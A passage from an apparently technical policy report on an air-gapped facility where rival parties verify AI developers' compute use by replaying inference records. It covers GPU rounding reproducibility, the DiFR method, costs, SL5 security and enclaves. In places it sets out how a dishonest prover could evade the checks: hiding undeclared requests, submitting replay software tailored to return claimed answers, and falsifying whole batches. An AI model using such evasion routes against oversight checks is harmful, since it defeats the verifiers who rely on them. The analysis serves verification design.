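Each party could use a routine job as cover for theft or tampering, so most jobs need approval from both. For example, the clusters run only programs that both parties have signed, so either party can block a software update. The parties could combine updates into a release every three months and keep the previous version as a fallback. Waiting for the next release is safer than it would be for machines on the internet, because outsiders can't reach the clusters to exploit a known flaw. But the prover could still exploit one by submitting a specially crafted record, so a serious flaw might justify stopping all checks until both parties have signed a fix.

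Engineers usually start with the error logs when they fix a fault, but these may contain pieces of the weights or of private conversations. The prover could instead let each machine send out one of 16 agreed error codes. Each code carries up to four bits, which would have to count towards the limit on leakage. If the codes weren't enough to diagnose the fault, the owner's engineers would have to visit and work under supervision.

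A new test needs the same two signatures as an update. The parties can save time by approving a general testing program once, so that later tests change only the questions and the marking rules.

Many AI models search the web or run other programs while they answer. Replay doesn't need a live connection, because any web page the model read came in through the network tap and the prover can supply it from storage. But a new test might require the model to browse freely, and the facility could offer only a stored copy of part of the web. Both sides would have to approve that copy, and it would go out of date.

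Isolation probably hampers interactive exploration most. An expert looking for dangerous abilities might ask 50 questions in an hour, basing each on the previous answer. If every question took a working day to approve, the same work would take ten weeks. The expert could instead work inside the facility under the prover's supervision, but would leave with everything they remembered. A safer compromise is for the expert to practise on a public model outside and submit a finished script.

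The owner chooses replacement hardware and the other parties inspect it. The parties could avoid most of the delay by keeping inspected spares under seal in the facility. Machines without disks would be easier to remove afterwards.

### Two terabytes and a new test

Suppose a company wants approval for a new model whose weights take up two terabytes, and the verifier wants to try a new test on it. The test has 500 questions and a marking program of 5,000 lines. Over a 10-gigabit one-way link, the weights take

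2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The receiver can't send a request for a lost packet, because nothing can travel back. The sender therefore has to either add extra data for repairing errors or send everything twice, which takes 53 minutes.

The human steps take much longer, but there seem to be no published timings for rival states reviewing software together. Human work took 96% of the time even in OpenMined's trial, where the partners trusted each other. At the slow end, Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), a contractor's guide, warns that operators of isolated government systems choose a model, software and hardware once and keep them for months.

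The estimate below assumes that a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for six hours a day and rereads everything after the first round of objections.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the marking program and settle objections | Prover and verifier, separately | 8 working days |
| Compile it separately, compare the results and sign | Prover and verifier | 1 day |
| Try it on a public model | Engineers from both sides | 2 days |
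| Send in the weights and the test | Company and verifier | 27–53 minutes |
| Hash the weights, check the commitment and load the model | All three clusters | About 1 hour |
| Run the test and compare verdicts | All three clusters | About 1 hour |
| Wipe the working memory | Owners of the clusters | About 43 minutes, by Amodo Design's estimate for one system |

The process takes about eleven and a half working days, and the machines run for less than four hours of that. A faster link would therefore save almost no time, while reusing approved code would save much more. If the test came with 500,000 lines of unfamiliar libraries, ten reviewers would need about two months to read them once. But once both sides have signed the test, running it on the next model can take half a day.

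### Why the same model gives different numbers

Unlike the test above, which measures how a model behaves, a replay should ideally reproduce the original rounding exactly. The rounding depends on the order in which the chip added its numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through a large open model, produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

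Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced the order of addition to both hardware and software. The chip's hardware fixes part of the order. An Nvidia A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total in one step, and other generations group the numbers differently. Software also splits each large multiplication into pieces, and it chooses the split according to the size of the job. That size depends on the number of requests the server is processing together, called the batch size, which changes with customer demand. Chips also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials, and these differ between generations.

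When Cankaya kept the conditions the same, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different A100s rented from two companies. The only random differences came from routines that let parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. He found such routines in the software for some compressed models, and in one case switching to another routine removed the randomness.

A prover that avoids these routines therefore has to log five things:

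1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed format the server used
3. how the servers divided the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
5. the batch size at each step

The facility also needs the random seed and sampling settings to reproduce the text as well as the probabilities behind it. Only the batch size changes between steps, so logging it adds one whole number per step. A server that processes some prompts while generating answers to others must also log the stage and length of each request.

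Small differences in software can change a model's internal values. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's basic software for GPUs, changed them by 1–5%, though moving from 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on the A100.

In these tests, the number of other requests in the batch often affected the result, but their content never did. This helps privacy because the facility can replay one customer's request without seeing the others. It may not hold for every system. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into numbers for searching and found that, with one compression method, the results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues say that some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, choose that part according to what else is in the batch. To replay one answer from such a system,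 the prover might have to bring dozens of other customers' conversations into the facility. An agreement could exclude such methods, but the prover would lose any efficiency they offered.

The prover could also use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. One version reduced output by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 models. Cankaya points out that the answers then no longer reveal the batch size. A prover could therefore process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones, and replay wouldn't expose it.

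### Replay without the same chip

The simplest way to reproduce a chip's rounding is to use another chip of the same kind. Cankaya compared seven GPU products and found that the two versions of the A100 matched each other, and that two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200. The A40 and L40S matched nothing else. One H200 could therefore replay work from a fleet of H100s, but a prover that also used A100s and L40S chips would need two more kinds of replay machine.

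He also wrote an emulator, a program that reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It matched every value he compared in one main part of the model on four types of chip. In the more complicated attention part, it matched all 71 million values on an A100. It also worked for an H100 in confidential-computing mode, so that mode need not prevent exact replay on a single chip. It failed only on very short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine he hadn't modelled.

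The three clusters need different chips for security but identical results for a verdict. Running the emulator on each cluster could solve this by letting chips from rival countries' suppliers produce the same bits. However, the emulator doesn't yet cover training, chips from other makers, or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models.

DiFR, the method in Amodo Design's pilot, tolerates small differences instead. The verifier runs the model with the prover's random seed and measures how far each recorded token falls short of the one the verifier's run would have chosen. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits. Two tokens were enough if the prover also saved a short summary of the model's internal values. Without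 the summaries, detecting subtler changes took 1,000–5,000 tokens.

DiFR is also faster because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, while Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put it at three to ten times in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. But this shortcut changes the order of the arithmetic, and when Cankaya tried it, he could no longer tell what batch size the prover had used.

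Different hardware weakens approximate checks too. In one DiFR test, the summaries had to be about 26 times larger when the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s than when both used H200s. When Cankaya replayed work from A100s on H100s without the emulator, he could still easily detect the wrong compression format, but he could not distinguish the effect of a false batch size from ordinary hardware differences.

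The verifier therefore has to update the facility each time the prover buys a new generation of chips, either by installing the same chips or by building a profile of them for the emulator. Building a profile requires a real chip to measure. One function alone required a four-gigabyte table with the result for every possible input. An agreement could require the prover to hand over a few unused chips of each new type before using that type. It would also have to let the facility keep old software and hardware profiles for as long as the verifier could challenge old records.

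Reviewing every version of the prover's software would take far too long, but much of that software can run on the untrusted executor, so the parties review only the instructor. The prover should commit to each version before it learns which records the verifier will pick. Otherwise, the prover could write a special version that returns the answer it claimed.

### How many chips the checks need

Most of the computation in a check may go to judging what the answer was for, rather than to replaying it. If the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token and an average record has 6,000 tokens, a replay takes 1.2 × 10^15 operations, at about two operations per parameter per token. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, could finish the replay in three seconds. An AI inspector of the same size that processed a million tokens while investigating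 the record would take 500 seconds on the same chip.

The minimum number of chips depends on memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so each cluster needs 16 of them to hold a two-terabyte model, and three clusters need 48. The table compares this total with a monitored data centre of 100,000 chips.

| Records checked per day | Chips for replay only | Chips for replay and AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
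| 300 | 48 (0.05%) | 48 (0.05%) |
| 3,000 | 48 (0.05%) | 54 (0.05%) |
| 1 million | 105 (0.1%) | About 17,500 (17%) |

If replay generates answers token by token, it could require up to ten times as many chips, or about 1% of the monitored chips in the bottom row. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. Replaying that many seems affordable, but inspecting them all in detail would cost more than his limit of 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Simple software could screen most records, leaving the AI inspector to examine a few thousand.

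Emulation on ordinary processors is slower. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 records a day would take about three high-end processors before allowing for the emulator's overhead. For 32,000 much longer records he gives about 275, which assumes the processors run at full speed. At the 60% he uses for the three-processor estimate, it would take about 460. He expects emulation to multiply these figures by at least ten, which gives about 30 to 4,600 processors per cluster. Thirty would fit in a rack, but 4,600 would be too many for a three-rack facility.

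The lower estimate covers 50 batches of 64 records each, or 3,200 records. By his calculation, checking that many gives a 96% chance of exposing a prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records. But if the prover falsified whole batches, the verifier would be making only 50 independent checks, and its chance would fall to about 5%. The verifier should therefore pick records from different batches.

### Guards cost more than chips

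At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 a chip, the 100,000 monitored chips cost $3 billion. Cankaya's ideal limit of 1% of that is $30 million, and his upper limit is $300 million. The 48 replay chips cost about $1.4 million, but hard drives for a year of records, earlier estimated at €22.5 million, would use up most of the ideal budget. Shielding could add as much as another 1%.

Staff may cost more than either. Filling one post day and night takes about five people. If the facility has 12 such posts for guards and engineers, and each person costs $200,000 a year, staff cost $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that protecting such secrets against the most capable states could require restricting staff's travel, remote work and communication, so salaries might have to be higher.

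On these assumptions, the total is about 4% of the price of the chips, which is above Cankaya's ideal but well below his upper limit. If the same chips were spread over 50 data centres, each with its own facility, staff alone would cost $3 billion over five years, as much as the chips. A prover with many small data centres therefore has a strong financial reason to share a facility among them, even though it would have to move secrets between sites.

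### Isolated AI systems in use

Governments already run large models without an internet connection. In 2024 Microsoft set one up for US intelligence agencies, and an executive told Fortune (2024) that it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put leading models on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven companies, while Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists eight, including Oracle. Claude was already in use on such networks through Palantir's Maven system, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Kobuke, who works for Google, describes a portable air-gapped computer on which the US Air Force can run work classified up to Secret.

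These systems show that a model can be useful without an internet connection. But they are much easier to run than an evaluation facility, because each has one owner who can approve an update alone.

Commercial AI companies have found isolation harder. RAND (2024) noted that customers expect constant online access, which limits how far a company can isolate its models. RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 (SL5) should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at about level 3. SecurityWeek reported RAND's judgement that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. An evaluation facility serves no customers, so it can accept much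 more isolation.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has drafted a standard for the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-gapped company network with a stricter zone inside it for the model weights. All code must be tested and signed before it can be used in the inner zone, even code for research on how the model works. Data from outside is held in a separate area for automated screening and human review. Large transfers out of the inner zone must go on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

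The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would require preparing the buildings and hardware years in advance. Cankaya aims to have his system ready in weeks or months. A facility with three racks might fit into an existing secure room, so it could be ready sooner than a whole data centre. Weeks still seems optimistic, since rivals would have to agree on the room and inspect each other's machines.

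RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more encouraging about the technology and concludes that SL5 facilities for running finished models can be built with proven parts. These facilities require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security rather than general business. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists similar choices, including tolerating delays and keeping as few people on site as possible.

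An evaluation facility can work under most of those limits, but permanently fixed software would prevent it from running new tests on old records, one of its main advantages. The parties could keep the one-way links and the machines that compare results unchanged for the life of the agreement, and allow changes only to the screening programs and replay software.

### The same jobs inside an enclave

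Confidential computing makes many of these jobs easier because the parties can check the software remotely instead of entering a room.

| Job | Air-gapped facility | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Update software or add a test | Both sides review and sign it, then send it through the one-way link | Both sides review it, then upload it and check the new hash remotely |
| Fix a fault | Engineers visit and work under supervision | Engineers can restart the machine remotely, but protected mode disables some diagnostic tools |
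| Use outside tools or data | The parties supply stored copies | Live connections are possible, but each is another way for data to leak |
| Explore a model | An expert goes inside or submits a script | An expert can work remotely if the developer accepts what the answers reveal |
| Replace hardware | The parties inspect a new machine or use a sealed spare | The parties can rent another machine if they trust its chips and its owner |

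Enclaves save less time on a new test than the table might suggest, because people have to read the code with either method. Most of the eleven working days in the example would remain. Enclaves save much more time on repairs and replacement hardware, and they slow well-configured inference by only a few per cent. They would be the obvious choice for a company and a regulator that trusted the chipmaker and the cloud provider.

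### When waiting does harm

Delay does little harm to an audit of old records, because the hashes already commit the prover to a fixed record of what it did. A verifier can also wait three weeks for results about a secret training run if the run takes months.

Approval before release is harder because the company loses money while it waits. If it releases a new version every ten working days, and each version needs a new test that takes eleven and a half, the backlog grows with every release. The company would have a good argument for skipping the tests. The parties could instead require the standard tests before release, which take half a day, and run any new test afterwards. A model with a newly discovered dangerous ability might be in public use for two weeks before the new test revealed the ability, so the agreement could limit early access to a small group of users.

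In an emergency, even half a day may be too long. If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the operator needs to stop it within minutes, and the facility can only help establish later what happened. The parties could sign a few emergency tests in advance and keep staff on call, but they couldn't safely review a new 5,000-line program overnight. They could also agree that the prover must suspend a suspected model until the check is finished. The prover would then want a quick check, but the verifier could raise false alarms to disrupt a rival's business, so the agreement would have to limit how often the verifier could demand a suspension.
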